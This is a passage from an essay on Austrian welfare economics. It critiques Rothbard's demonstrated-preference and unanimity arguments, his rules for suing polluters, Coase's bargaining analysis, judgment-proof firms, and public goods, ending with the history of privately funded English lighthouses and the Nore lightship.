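But the same reasoning applies to robbery. A woman who hands a highwayman her purse to save her life also prefers the better of two options. Fegley and Israel say that she doesn't gain, because she is paying for a life that already belongs to her. That is surely right, but it depends on a view about who owns what, since her action shows the same thing as the blackmailed man's. Fegley and Israel accept this, and call a theory of property the "logical prerequisite" of welfare economics. They also say that in 1956 Rothbard took the ethics of free exchange for granted while claiming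 to reach his conclusions without any ethical judgement.

This concession considerably weakens Rothbard's argument, because someone who thinks that residents own a share of the town's air, or that a city may charge people for living in it, can follow his steps to a different conclusion. Megger quotes Mateusz Machaj, another economist of the Austrian school, who observes that a tax clerk and the administrator of a private building both ask people for money. We cannot use economic theory to distinguish them until we decide who owns what. Rothbard also argued that the free market has no separate "distribution" of wealth to criticise, because people's money comes from services that they or their ancestors sold. That argument, too, holds only if nobody's ancestors got rich by conquest or theft.

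Austrians might try to avoid the ethical question by asking who physically controls a thing instead of who owns it. Megger uses some cases to show why this fails.

| What somebody demands | Does it threaten what the other person physically controls? | Does it threaten what the other person owns? |
|---|---|---|
| A robber wants your money or your life | Yes | Yes |
| A blackmailer wants your money or he will ruin your reputation | No | No |
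| A friend who has borrowed your bicycle wants $10 or he will wreck it | No | Yes |
| You want your stolen wallet back or you will hit the thief | Yes | No |

If physical control were the test, the friend with the bicycle would be making an ordinary offer and the thief would be the victim of coercion. Few Austrians would accept that, so they need a theory of property.

In Wysocki and Dominiak's other case, a man has a broken refrigerator in his back yard and can't be bothered to get rid of it. He sees a thief carrying it off, is delighted, and does nothing to stop him. They argue that the thief has violated the man's rights but made him better off.

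Fegley and Israel answer that a real observer could not know the owner was pleased, since the owner might have been afraid of the thief or too lazy to get up. They also say that if he did welcome the removal, the thief did not violate his rights. The first answer is fair, but someone who pays a tax without protest may also be frightened, lazy or content. The second makes a rights violation depend on the owner's private feelings, which nobody can observe according to the first answer.

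This debate goes back at least to 2019, when Wysocki and Megger criticised Rothbard's theory and Wiśniewski (2019) defended it in *Austrian welfare economics*. Wysocki and Dominiak, who do not reject Austrian thought as a whole, advise its libertarian wing to stop defining welfare in terms of justice and to treat the two as separate ideals. A defender of free markets could then admit that some just exchanges do harm and still think people have a right to make them.

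### From "nothing" to "never"

Rothbard reasoned that if a government forbids two people to trade, both lose. But the officials who imposed the ban must expect to gain, or they would not have imposed it. Since some people gain and others lose, he wrote, economists "can therefore say nothing about social utility in this case". Soon afterwards he concluded that "no act of government whatever can increase social utility".

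David Prychitko, an economist trained in the Austrian tradition, called this "a careless self-contradiction" in a 1993 article. In the title, he accuses Austrian welfare economics of formalism and asks whether it is "another pretense of knowledge", echoing Hayek's criticism of economists who claim to know more than they can. The charge fits Rothbard's argument about the state, because he judged every government that has ever existed without examining what any of them did, and an economist can't tell from two definitions whether a public project such as a sewer was worth building.

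Caplan also argues that if economists can say nothing about an act that benefits some people and harms others, they can't condemn it either, so Rothbard can't call rent control or communism inefficient. He concludes that the theory justifies agnosticism about the benefits of state action, not denial of them. Rothbard admitted in 1976 that "we cannot say that any action of the State decreases social utility". Joseph Salerno, another Austrian, has argued that intervention does lower social welfare, but only by disregarding the gains of officials and the people they favour.

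Wysocki and Dominiak (2024) defend Rothbard in *Social welfare, interventionism, and indeterminacy*. They note that his critics call the effect of intervention on welfare "indeterminate", a word he did not use, and that it could mean two things. If the indeterminacy is strong, welfare may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. If it is weak, welfare may have fallen or stayed the same, but not risen. Wysocki and Dominiak think Rothbard meant the weak kind, and that his economic case against the state is therefore powerful.

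Wysocki and Dominiak's main argument starts from Rothbard's wording of the unanimity rule, which lets economists say that welfare has risen only if nobody has lost. When somebody has lost, economists cannot say that welfare has risen, and Wysocki and Dominiak conclude that it has not. But that doesn't follow, because welfare could have risen without economists being able to say so.

The same reasoning, which treats what economists cannot say as untrue, would also imply that no government has ever lowered welfare. Under a matching rule, economists can say that welfare has fallen only if somebody has lost and nobody has gained. Officials always expect to gain from what they impose, so economists could never say that an intervention had lowered welfare.

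Wysocki and Dominiak also argue that their reading frees Rothbard from contradiction and fits his hostility to the state. Those are good reasons to think he meant the claim, but they do not make it true. He could make it true by definition, if "social welfare has risen" meant only that somebody has gained and nobody has lost. Then no act that harms anyone could raise social welfare. But when we applied this definition to a tax-funded sewer, we would learn only what we probably already knew, that somebody did not want to pay for it.

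Rothbard's evidence for that loss is also weaker than his own method requires. Someone who pays a tax shows only that they prefer paying to being prosecuted. Rothbard inferred that some people would not have paid voluntarily, because otherwise the state would not need to force them. This is very likely right, but it is a guess about a choice nobody has faced, and he refused to make similar guesses about the envious man. The Czech economist Michal Kvasnička noticed that even robbery is a problem for the strictest version of demonstrated preference, because someone who is robbed while asleep takes no action and so demonstrates no loss.

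Repealing an intervention fails the unanimity rule too. Suppose that a government stops subsidising sugar farmers. The taxpayers gain and the farmers lose, so an economist who follows Rothbard cannot say that either paying the subsidy or ending it raises social welfare. Rothbard gave a similar example, a change that benefits 99% of people and removes a government subsidy from the other 1%. He used it to show that adding up satisfactions cannot settle an ethical question, since enslaving the 1% might also benefit the other 99%. But he plainly counted the people who lost their subsidy as losers. His conclusion about acts of government, taken literally, covers repeal too, since taxes pay the salaries of the legislators who vote for it.

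Rothbard's defenders can say that the farmers had no right to the money, and that once the subsidy has ended, every trade in sugar benefits both sides. The first point is ethical, and many non-Austrians would agree with it. The second is true of trades made after the repeal, but people also traded voluntarily before it, and the rule gives no way to compare the two situations. Fegley and Israel suggest a smaller correction, that Rothbard should have written "state" where he wrote "government". If everyone affected had consented to a government, its acts could pass the unanimity rule, but no state that relies on compulsory taxes can show such consent.

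The argument still has supporters. In *What Rothbard Can Teach the Public about Public Economics*, presented at the 2026 Austrian Economics Research Conference, Fegley used demonstrated preference to argue that claims of market failure have no scientific basis, because they contradict what people reveal through their choices. This may be true of some claims, but not of the one about factory smoke, since some of the neighbours reveal a preference for cleaner air by paying to filter the smoke out.

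Some objections come from admirers of Mises. Gunning (2003), in *Austrian Welfare Economics*, argues that Rothbard misread his teacher. Mises assumed, for the purposes of theory, that people choose what they do, but he did not claim that an observer can deduce a preference from any piece of behaviour, since people also act from habit or reflex. According to Gunning, Mises wanted economists to examine the arguments for a policy and ask whether it would achieve what its supporters intend, rather than judge whether it raises social welfare. If a rent ceiling leaves tenants unable to find a flat, supporters who wanted to help tenants have a reason to change their minds, and economists can show this without adding up gains and losses.

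This test is more useful than Rothbard's because it can give different results for different policies. Supporters of the smoke tax want less smoke without closing the factories, and in the factory town a tax of $30 a unit would achieve that.

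## Property rights and lawsuits in place of taxes

Mises accepted much of Pigou's account of smoke. In *Human Action* (1949), he wrote that a firm's calculations are "manifestly defective" when a considerable part of its costs falls on other people. But he argued that owners ignore the smoke because legislators left gaps in the law of liability, the rules on who must pay for damage. If owners could claim every benefit from their property and had to bear every harm it did, he thought, they would take all these effects into account.

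Mises thought some of these gaps were deliberate. To encourage industry, governments gave the owners of factories and railways subsidies and cheap credit, and for the same reason excused them from paying for smoke, noise and accidents. He wanted legislators to close the gaps and to allow private ownership of things nobody owned. People who cut timber on unowned land do not replant, because they have no claim on the next crop. The great landowners of central Europe kept their forests in good condition, he wrote, because they felt secure in owning them. Conservation laws did little, since officials did not dare to enforce them against Bohemian magnates.

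In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard wrote that nineteenth-century American judges knew what factory smoke did and chose to let it violate property rights. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he cites a 1919 case in which the Supreme Court of Georgia held that nobody could sue over air pollution that was reasonably necessary to the enjoyment of life and indispensable to progress. The ruling supports his charge, since the court acknowledged the pollution and refused a remedy.

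Cordato's article in Mises Daily explains why a tax would not satisfy these writers. Cordato defines pollution as a conflict between people who want to use the same resource in incompatible ways, so Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, cannot pollute it. In the factory town, the $30 tax reduces the smoke, but the neighbours still breathe some without having agreed to it, and the treasury keeps the money. Cordato would consider the conflict unresolved until somebody established who had the right to the air.

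### Rothbard's rules

Rothbard would make an action illegal only if it physically invades another person's body or property. Inventing a better razor blade may ruin a competitor, but it would be legal because it involves no such invasion. Soot landing on a neighbour's washing is a physical invasion, so Rothbard would let the neighbour sue for damages and for an injunction, a court order to stop.

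The polluter would be strictly liable, meaning that he must pay for the harm even if he took reasonable care. Rothbard illustrates this with an 1896 case in which a storekeeper facing a riot shot a plain-clothes policeman who had come to help him. The appeal court accepted that a reasonable man might have made the same mistake. Rothbard thought the storekeeper should have paid, because the policeman had not attacked him. By the same reasoning, a factory owner could not avoid liability by showing that he ran his furnace as carefully as anybody else. Lewin, in *Pollution Externalities*, also recommends strict liability, as a less ambitious alternative to calculating social costs.

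Rothbard treated smoke, soot and bad smells as invasions in themselves, so a neighbour could stop them without proving further harm. He compared gases and particles that nobody can see or smell to radio waves, which cross land without interfering with its use. A neighbour would have to prove that such gases and particles did harm in order to stop them.

Rothbard set a very demanding standard of proof. In most civil cases the side with the better evidence wins, even if it is only slightly better. Rothbard thought a 51% case was scarcely better than chance and wanted every court to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, as criminal courts do. The victim would have to show that this polluter caused this injury, as directly as in the statement "A hit B". Statistics would not be enough. He argued that a higher rate of lung cancer among smokers does not prove that smoking caused any particular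 case, because many smokers never get the disease and some who get it never smoked. He wrote that in doubtful cases "it is far better to let an aggressive act slip through" than to coerce somebody innocent.

Finally, an established polluter could continue, because Rothbard believed that people come to own unowned resources by being the first to use them, and he applied this to noise and smoke. An airport surrounded by empty land acquires the right to keep making its current level of noise, and people who later build houses there cannot complain unless the noise increases. If the factories in the town had been making 50 units when the first house went up, the householders could object only to smoke from the next 30. In *Private Property Rights, Economic Freedom, and Professor Coase*, Block (2003) imagines a chemical plant that fills an empty square mile with its fumes. He writes that anyone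 who moves in afterwards and sues deserves "only the back of the hand from the judge".

This rule gives people a good reason to think before building a house near a chimney. It also gives the first factory in an empty valley a free right to pollute the air of everyone who ever lives there. An owner who expects houses to be built nearby therefore has an incentive to pollute as much as possible before they are.

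### Coase and the Austrians

The rule would have changed the result of a famous English case, *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879). A London confectioner had used a heavy mortar and pestle in his kitchen for decades. A doctor who lived behind him built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, and the noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The judges ordered the confectioner to stop. Rothbard thought this unjust, because the confectioner had been there first.

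Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought the judges had misunderstood what they were deciding. He saw the harm as reciprocal, since stopping the noise would hurt the confectioner just as the noise hurt the doctor. For him, the important question was whether the machinery added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's. If the two could bargain freely, they would reach the same arrangement whoever won the case.

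He gives the example of a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. The owner could stop the smoke with a device that costs $90 a year, or the neighbours could avoid it by moving, which would cost them $40 a year. Suppose that bargaining is free. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner offers them, say, $65 to move. They gain $25, and he saves $25 because he doesn't need the device. If the factory has the right to smoke, the neighbours move and pay the $40 themselves. They move in both cases, and the right determines only who pays.

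If bargaining would cost $60 in lawyers' fees and lost time, nobody would bargain, because a deal could save at most $50, the difference in cost between the device and the move.

| Who has the right | Bargaining is free | A bargain costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours | Neighbours move, at a cost of $40 | Factory fits the device, at a cost of $90 |
| The factory | Neighbours move, at a cost of $40 | Neighbours move, at a cost of $40 |

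Coase thought that when bargaining is this expensive, judges should consider the economic consequences of their decisions. Here, that would mean ruling for the factory, which would save $50 a year. Rothbard's judge would ask who came first. If it was the neighbours, the factory would have to stop the smoke, even though this would cost $50 a year more.

Block calls Coase's judge a kind of central planner. Because he regards costs as subjective, he thinks no judge could discover that moving would cost the neighbours $40. He adds that if ownership depended on judges' estimates, there would soon be no market prices on which to base those estimates. That would be a serious danger if judges reopened every title to land, but Coase did not propose this. He wanted judges to consider consequences only so far as they could without making people too unsure of their rights.

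Block's point about subjective cost also creates a problem for his own remedy. He would give a homeowner damages as well as an injunction, and a judge who awards damages has to put a figure on the harm. An injunction avoids this problem for future smoke, because the homeowner can name the price at which he would tolerate it. But for soot that has already fallen, the judge has to make the kind of estimate that many Austrians consider impossible.

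The Austrians have a better argument about people who love what they own. Rothbard describes a farmer so attached to an orchard that it would take $1 million to compensate him for damage from a railway's smoke. Suppose he has only $50,000 and a device to stop the smoke costs $120,000. If he has the right to clean air, the railway buys the device, because he won't give up that right for less than $1 million. If the railway has the right to emit smoke, he can't afford the device and the smoke continues. So the result depends on who has the right, even if bargaining is free. Block argued along these lines against Demsetz for more than twenty years, and *Toward a Clarification of the Block-Demsetz Debate on Psychic Income and Externalities* (Brooks, 2007) reviews their dispute.

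Block's moral objection is simpler. *Undermining Property Rights* (North, 2002) begins with Block's retort, "Coase, get your cattle off my land." Someone who would rather spend an extra $50 a year than make families leave their homes has not miscalculated, and Coase did not claim otherwise. He measured output by its market value, but also wrote that problems of welfare economics must "ultimately dissolve into a study of aesthetics and morals".

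Coase's reasoning even gives Rothbard's rule about newcomers some support. Coase pointed out that if a factory pays a tax equal to the damage it causes, each household that settles nearby raises the tax but has no reason to consider the increase, so too many people may live there. Under Rothbard's rule, newcomers would have to put up with the smoke, so they would take it into account.

Coase was closer to Pigou on ordinary town smoke than his reputation suggests. He thought economists overestimated the advantages of regulation, but wrote that it was particularly likely to help when smoke affects many people, because bargaining among them would cost too much.

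### Many chimneys and many neighbours

Suppose that 40 factories in the town make two units each and that their smoke reaches a thousand households. Each household loses $2.40 in all, or six cents for each factory, which is too little to sue over.

Rothbard's rules make such suits even harder. He would not let plaintiffs force factories that had acted separately into a single trial. Each factory would owe only its own share of the damage, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that share beyond reasonable doubt. He acknowledged that if courts followed his rules strictly, victims of air pollution would generally "accomplish very little".

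In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everybody affected and the result binds all who do not opt out, so one trial could deal with the whole $2,400. Rothbard rejected such class actions because they bind people who never agreed to sue. He would let neighbours combine only if each chose to join. A less strict Austrian could accept class actions, but they would not solve every case. An American court dismissed a suit on behalf of more than seven million residents of Los Angeles County against 293 companies because it was unmanageable.

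Injunctions work better. Since soot is visible, a single household could stop a factory's smoke without proving any loss. If a filter costs $10 a unit, every factory would buy one, just as it would under a tax on smoke, but the government would not need to know that the smoke does $30 of harm per unit.

Without a filter, the factories would have to buy permission to emit smoke from all thousand households. If each household asked only for what the smoke cost it, the factories would pay $30 a unit and sell 50 units, the same number as under the best tax. The neighbours would receive the $1,500 that would go to the treasury under the tax. But any household could refuse, or demand a large part of the buyers' gain for itself. If one held out and the factories closed, the town would lose the $800 it had when nobody did anything about the smoke.

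Caplan raises the case of a million polluters in *Bet On It Book Club*, a series of posts on Rothbard's *For a New Liberty*. When a million people pollute the air, nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that any one of them harmed a particular victim, so the right not to be polluted has no practical effect. The same difficulty arises with climate change in an article from the Mises Institute. In its example, a woman in Florida whose garden floods could in theory sue Chevron, and if the company had caused 3.5% of the damage, it would owe her 3.5% of the cost. But she would first have to prove the connection beyond reasonable doubt, as Rothbard's standard requires.

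Rothbard saw the problem with cars and proposed a way round it. If roads were private, people living beside a road could sue its owner for the exhaust that drifted off it, and the owner would then allow only clean cars. This ingenious proposal would reduce a million defendants to a few, but it conflicts with Rothbard's own rule that only the person who commits an invasion is liable for it. He used that rule to excuse car manufacturers, and it would also excuse road owners, because drivers produce the exhaust.

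### Harm known only as a probability

Suppose that 100 people in a city get a lung disease every year, and the number rises to 150 after a plant starts emitting an invisible gas. If nothing else has changed, the plant causes 50 cases a year. But no doctor can tell which 50, and the chance that the gas caused any particular patient's illness is one in three. All 150 patients would lose if they sued, under both Rothbard's standard and the ordinary civil one.

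If the gas raised the number of cases to 300, the chance that it caused any one patient's illness would be two in three. An ordinary court might then make the plant pay all 300 patients, although it had harmed only 200. Under Rothbard's standard, the plant would still pay nobody. A government could tax the plant for 50 cases or for 200 without identifying the patients harmed.

The ozone that Deschênes and his colleagues studied is an even harder case for a lawsuit. It formed in the air from the emissions of more than 2,500 generators and boilers, so a patient would have to prove which of them had made her ill. When a writer on environmental law complained that victims could almost never prove who had harmed them, Rothbard answered that if so, "we must assent uncomplainingly". His standard protects innocent firms from paying for other people's pollution, but it leaves 50 sick people a year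 without compensation and gives the plant no reason to stop.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Rothbard would also let people use force against an imminent attack, but not against conduct that is only dangerous. He therefore opposed building codes, which burden builders whose buildings have not collapsed. If a building did collapse, the victims could sue. He argued that the law can't reduce risk overall, only move it from one person to another.

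Everyone imposes some risk on others, and a government that banned every risk would have to ban driving. But Rothbard's claim that the law can only shift risk is wrong about buildings. A steel beam that costs the builder a little money may save the lives of everyone inside without making anyone else less safe. Damages cannot bring back the dead, so a lawsuit can save lives only if the builder, expecting to pay, installs the beam beforehand. He will expect to pay only if he has enough money to cover the damages.

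Someone too poor to pay for the harm they may cause is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects behavior. A person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm will behave as if the harm were $30,000, because they can't lose more. The same is true of a large firm if the harm exceeds its assets.

Suppose a firm worth $800 billion does work that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with $5,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $5,000 billion, or $50 billion. The firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion. That is 16% of the expected harm, whatever the chance of a disaster. A $10 billion precaution that removed the danger would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $8 billion, so the firm would not take it.

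The true figure is probably below 16%. A firm's market value depends largely on the profits investors expect, and much of that value would vanish on the day of the disaster, before any victim could claim it.

Strict liability, the Austrian choice, also deals with this problem worse than its main rival, the negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose that a precaution costing $6 billion would halve the chance of a disaster to 0.5%, preventing $25 billion of expected harm. A strictly liable firm would save only $4 billion, half of its expected loss, so it would not take the precaution. Under the negligence rule, a firm that took it would escape liability and save the full $8 billion, so it would do so. Fewer disasters would therefore happen under the negligence rule, although the victims of a careful firm would recover nothing, compared with up to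 16% of their losses under strict liability.

### Insurance, bonds and prison

Rothbard approved of insurance, and of bonds by which one party guarantees another's obligations, as long as buying them was voluntary. Shavell explains why a judgment-proof firm may decline to buy insurance. Fair insurance against the whole $5,000 billion would cost $50 billion, and $42 billion of that would cover losses the firm would never have to pay. An insurer would also need to be able to pay $5,000 billion, or it would be judgment-proof itself.

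Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay the full expected cost of its work, so it would go ahead only if the work was worth that much. If the insurer could check that the firm had taken the $6 billion precaution, it would cut the premium by $25 billion, and the firm would take the precaution. If the insurer could not check, a fully insured firm would have no financial reason to be careful, whereas an uninsured firm would have $800 billion at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion, and warns that requiring firms to own a minimum amount may keep out some whose work would be worthwhile. Rothbard could not accept compulsion, because it uses force against a firm that has not yet invaded anyone.

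He also rejected another of Shavell's remedies, letting victims sue people connected with whoever caused the harm, such as employers or shareholders. Rothbard wrote that only individuals act, not corporations. On this view, a technician who opened the wrong valve would owe the $5,000 billion, and the employer would owe nothing unless he had ordered it. A technician with $300,000 in savings could pay far less of the damages than the firm could.

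Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, and Rothbard's and Shavell's views are closer on this point. Rothbard suggested that victims might be able to seek imprisonment or forced labour as well as damages. Shavell thought criminal penalties would sometimes work where lawsuits do not, but pointed out that they are expensive. An executive who feared prison would have a reason to take the $6 billion precaution, at least if he expected the victims to be able to prove his responsibility beyond reasonable doubt.

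## Public goods and free riders

Courts can make a polluter pay for harm, but they do not usually make people pay for benefits they never ordered. Rothbard, who counted smoke as an invasion of property, wrote in *Welfare Economics* that the only real "external economy" problem was the free rider, who benefits from what other people pay for. He could not see why this troubled economists so much. Their concern is that if everybody waits for others to pay, a public good may be provided in too small a quantity or not at all.

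### Ten houses by a river

Suppose that ten households live beside a river that floods. Each can put $100 towards an earth bank. Every $100 makes the bank higher and saves each of the ten households $30 in expected flood damage, whether or not it paid. The $100 therefore does $300 of good, but only $30 of it goes to the household that spent the money. One household's gain or loss depends on what the others do:

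| | Nobody else pays | Five others pay | All nine others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays $100 | −$70 | +$80 | +$200 |
| It pays nothing | $0 | +$150 | +$270 |

Whatever the others do, the household is $70 better off if it keeps its money. If all ten households reason this way, there is no bank, and each gains nothing when it could have gained $200.

In the early 1950s the American economist William Baumol used this kind of reasoning to argue that people consent to some taxes. In Rothbard's summary, each person would most like everybody else to be forced to pay (worth $270 here). Since that is impractical, the person must choose between a rule that forces nobody to pay, worth $0, and a rule that forces everybody to pay, worth $200. Everyone would choose to be taxed along with the others, so Baumol concluded that the tax is really voluntary.

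### Rothbard's answers

Rothbard replied that if everybody preferred paying to going without, they would agree to pay, "bravely, if a bit reluctantly", and nobody would need to force them. But if the ten households merely promised each other to pay, each would still save $70 by breaking its word. If instead a builder starts work only when all ten have signed a binding agreement, a household that refuses to sign gets no bank and loses the $200 it would have gained. All ten therefore have a reason to sign, and the government only has to enforce the contract.

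Milei made a similar point at the Hoover Institution about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed. He objected that the puzzle works only because the prisoners cannot interact, and said that two communities on opposite banks of a river would pool their money for a bridge if the state stayed out of the way. He is right that people who can talk can also make contracts. But his bridge is an easy case because its owner could charge a toll, whereas flood protection cannot be given to one house and withheld from the next.

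As with smoke, contracts become much harder to arrange as the number of people grows. If ten thousand households live by the river and each $100 spent on the bank still does $300 of good, each household's share of that good is three cents. A contract that needed every signature would let any one household stop the bank from being built. Suppose instead that the builder needs only 9,000 signatures to start. A household that expects 9,000 others to sign gains $270 if it stays out and about $170 if it joins. Caplan thinks that Rothbard was right to ask why people do not bargain their way to a solution, and that transaction costs are most of the answer.

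Rothbard's strongest reply to Baumol is that one dissenter is enough to make a tax involuntary. If one of the ten houses stands on a hill, the bank is useless to its owner, who loses the $100 tax. Another resident might simply prefer that nobody be forced to do anything. The town could exempt people who do not benefit, but then some of the families by the river would claim not to mind floods to avoid paying. So Baumol could not show that any real tax is voluntary. But this doesn't show that the bank is a mistake, because the nine households by the river gain $200 each, and $12 from each would more than repay the owner on the hill.

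Rothbard also accused Baumol of circular reasoning. He argued that people shirk their taxes because the state supplies its services whether or not they pay, so their shirking results from state provision and cannot justify it. This is true of taxes, but the example of the ten households has no state. The households keep their money because an embankment would protect them whoever built it.

Rothbard also denied that some goods are special because people consume them jointly. An audience shares a theatre, and nobody could buy a car cheaply if many others did not want one too, yet governments need not run theatres or car factories. Some people say that the state must supply protection and roads because markets cannot exist without them. Rothbard similarly replied that markets cannot exist without food or paper either. These are good replies to vague claims about "collective wants", but they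 don't resolve the river example, because a theatre can turn away people without tickets.

Rothbard's last answer is that free riders harm nobody. If two people pay for a dam and a third benefits, he argues, all three are better off, and taxing the third would be like taxing someone who enjoys the sight of a neighbour's garden. In the example, four households could build a low bank by themselves. Each would pay $100 and save $120, while the other six would each save $120 without paying. Nobody would be worse off, as Rothbard said, but the ten households would gain only $800 in total, compared with $2,000 from the bank that all ten could pay for. The problem is that nobody spends the additional $600 that would bring another $1,800 in benefits.

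Rothbard would have denied that anybody can know this. He would have said that the six could have paid for a higher bank if they had wanted one, and in a passage Caplan quotes, he asks by what "mysterious process" the critics know that people wanted something they did not buy. But a household that keeps its $100, like the families who burn rubbish in Megger's example, shows only that it prefers the money to $30 worth of protection, not to the $300 worth it would get if everyone paid. Its demonstrated preference therefore cannot show whether the high bank is worth building.

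An official who wants to build the bank still has to find out whether the $30 figure is right. Caplan concedes that economists have too often forgotten that people may value a public good at less than it costs. He adds that governments have free riders too. A voter who spends a weekend checking whether the bank is sound does all the work but shares the benefit with everybody else.

### Hoppe and Hayek

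Hoppe's *Fallacies of the Public Goods Theory and the Production of Security* (1989) extends Rothbard's attack by arguing that there is no fixed line between public and private goods. Hoppe reasons that something is a good only because somebody cares about it, so the colour of a person's underwear becomes a public good once other people start to care. Like Block, who used the examples of flower boxes and soap, he points out that roses and deodorant benefit people who don't pay for them. New technology can also move the line, as cable television did when it let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid.

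These examples show that calling something a public good is not enough to justify a tax. But roses and deodorant are produced without one because the buyer gets enough of the benefit to want them anyway. If $100 spent on the bank saved the household that paid it $120, each household would pay regardless of what the others did. To tell whether free riding will prevent something from being produced, people have to compare the buyer's own share of the benefit with the cost, but they don't have to decide whether it is a public good.

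Hoppe next argues, correctly, that economists cannot get from "the market will not produce this" to "the state should" without a moral premise, which they usually leave out. He says the missing premise must be that anyone may use force against people who benefit from something without helping to pay for it, and that this would lead to chaos. But economists could defend a much narrower premise, for example that a government may tax people only when the tax leaves nearly all of them better off in their own judgment. A follower of Hoppe would still reject this premise, but on moral grounds.

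He also argues that public goods waste resources even if people want them. He says that money for the bank has to come from something else, and that if people had preferred the bank, they would have spent the money on it without being forced. According to Caplan, Mises similarly thought that each subsidised project displaced one that consumers wanted more. This argument repeats Rothbard's mistake about what people choose between. No household can buy the high bank for $100, so a household that spends the money on a coat has not ranked the coat above the high bank.

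Hoppe names Hayek, along with Samuelson and Milton Friedman, among the economists who make the argument for public goods. Hayek accepted much of it. In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), he wrote that governments should use taxes to provide services that markets cannot provide, or cannot provide adequately, such as flood protection. He opposed a government monopoly on these services and thought the government could pay for a service without managing it. This fits his view that rules must be general, since a tax that everyone pays on the same terms can be as predictable as any other law.

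Mises, too, wanted a tax-funded state to protect people and property. Hoppe calls that position inconsistent. He argues that if it is wrong to use force against peaceful people, it is wrong to tax them for protection, and that private firms should sell security like any other service.

### Lighthouses

Economists used to illustrate the free-rider problem with lighthouses. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for profit without a compulsory levy, because its owner could not make passing ships pay. Samuelson made the same point in his textbook a century later. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, complained that no economist had thoroughly studied how lighthouses were paid for, and examined histories and parliamentary reports on the English ones.

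From the early seventeenth century, private investors built lighthouses under patents from the Crown. An investor collected signatures from shipowners who said they wanted a light and would pay for it, and the Crown then gave the investor the right to charge ships a fixed toll. Agents in the ports, often customs officials, worked out which lighthouses a ship had passed and charged it for each one according to the ship's size. Between 1610 and 1675, private investors built at least ten lighthouses, while Trinity House, an old guild of seamen and the chief public authority, built none.

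Some of these investors took large risks. Trinity House thought a lighthouse on the Eddystone Rocks, 14 miles off Plymouth, would be almost impossible to build. Henry Winstanley finished one in 1699, but four years later a storm destroyed it and killed him. He had spent £8,000 and taken in £4,000. Two other men built a new one by 1709, and it stood until a fire in 1755. Other owners did very well. When the government decided to bring all lighthouses under Trinity House in 1836, the owners of the Skerries lighthouse, off Wales, received £445,000.

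Milei said at Hoover that Coase had examined all the lighthouses of the nineteenth century and discovered "that they were all private". Coase's figures do not support this. Private owners or organisations ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820, and 14 of 56 in 1834. By 1842 they ran only local lights that served particular harbours. Private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses standing in 1820, which is the figure closest to Milei's claim. He could also count Trinity House as private, which is how it described itself in 1853, when it tried to keep its surplus income for charity. The government replied that Trinity House held the money in trust for the public.

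The larger problem with Milei's claim is that private lighthouse owners did not depend on willing customers. Candela and Geloso (2018), in *The lightship in economics*, quote the economist Elodie Bertrand's remark that the King helped owners collect their dues, "if necessary with fines or prison sentences". Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, disputes Coase's conclusion that England had a relatively efficient, privately financed system. Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, finds that the government did more for lighthouse owners than for sellers of other goods, and more than Coase had suggested. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute accepts his findings, including that owners needed permission to build and had monopoly privileges.

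Coase knew about the patents and tolls. He described the government's role as establishing and enforcing property rights, and thought collecting tolls was no different from collecting any other debt a shipowner might have. But a shipowner who buys rope has agreed to the price, while one whose ship passes a lighthouse owes the toll even if he never signed the petition and would rather have saved the money. In the example of the river, this is like letting a private firm build the bank and giving it the right to charge all ten households. Coase's evidence therefore disproves the claim that only a government can build and run a lighthouse, but it doesn't disprove Mill's claim about compulsory levies. Coase partly admits this when he suggests that Mill may have meant to allow private lighthouses funded by such a levy.

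### The ship at the Nore

Candela and Geloso found a better case for the Austrians. In October 1731 David Avery and Robert Hamblin moored a ship with two lanterns on its mast at the Nore, a sandbank in the Thames estuary. Their patent covered only an invention for telling one light from another and gave them no right to collect dues. They asked captains to pay sixpence for a ship under 100 tons, a shilling for one up to 200 tons, and one and sixpence for anything larger. A 150-ton ship would pay them 12 pence, compared with about 37 pence at a lighthouse that charged a farthing a ton, one of the lowest rates.

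To deal with free riders, lighthouse builders left parchments in London coffee-houses, including Lloyd's, where shipowners and captains could sign a promise to pay. The economist Earl Brubaker later explained why this can work. A supplier cannot stop ships from seeing a light once it exists, but can refuse to provide it until enough people have promised money. Merchants who met daily in the same coffee-house could also shun anyone who broke such a promise.

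Within two months, Trinity House asked the Crown to cancel the patent, arguing that Avery and Hamblin had no right to put up lights or to receive "any Duties or Contributions" for them. The Crown cancelled it in 1732, but the ship stayed in service. In 1733 Avery agreed to pay Trinity House £100 a year for permission to run it for 61 years.

Candela and Geloso estimate that Avery's lightship cost between £298 and £345 a year to run and could have earned £675 a year in dues, in 1832 prices. It would therefore have covered its running costs if ships paid between 44% and 51% of what they owed. The estimate is cautious because it leaves out revenue from smaller ships and subscriptions, but no accounts survive to show how much ships paid. Avery told Trinity House that he had spent £2,000 on fitting out, or about £3,500 in 1832 prices. Candela and Geloso think this probably included running costs.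 If it did not, he would have needed about ten years to recover the money even if every ship had paid.

The best evidence that captains paid voluntarily for the light, at least for a while, comes from an opponent, the clerk of Trinity House, who wrote with some contempt that Avery had collected money in London without authority. The experiment lasted only two years before Avery reached an agreement with Trinity House, so nobody can know whether captains would have kept paying once the novelty wore off. Trinity House is to blame for that uncertainty, which supports Candela and Geloso's description of the case as a government failure.

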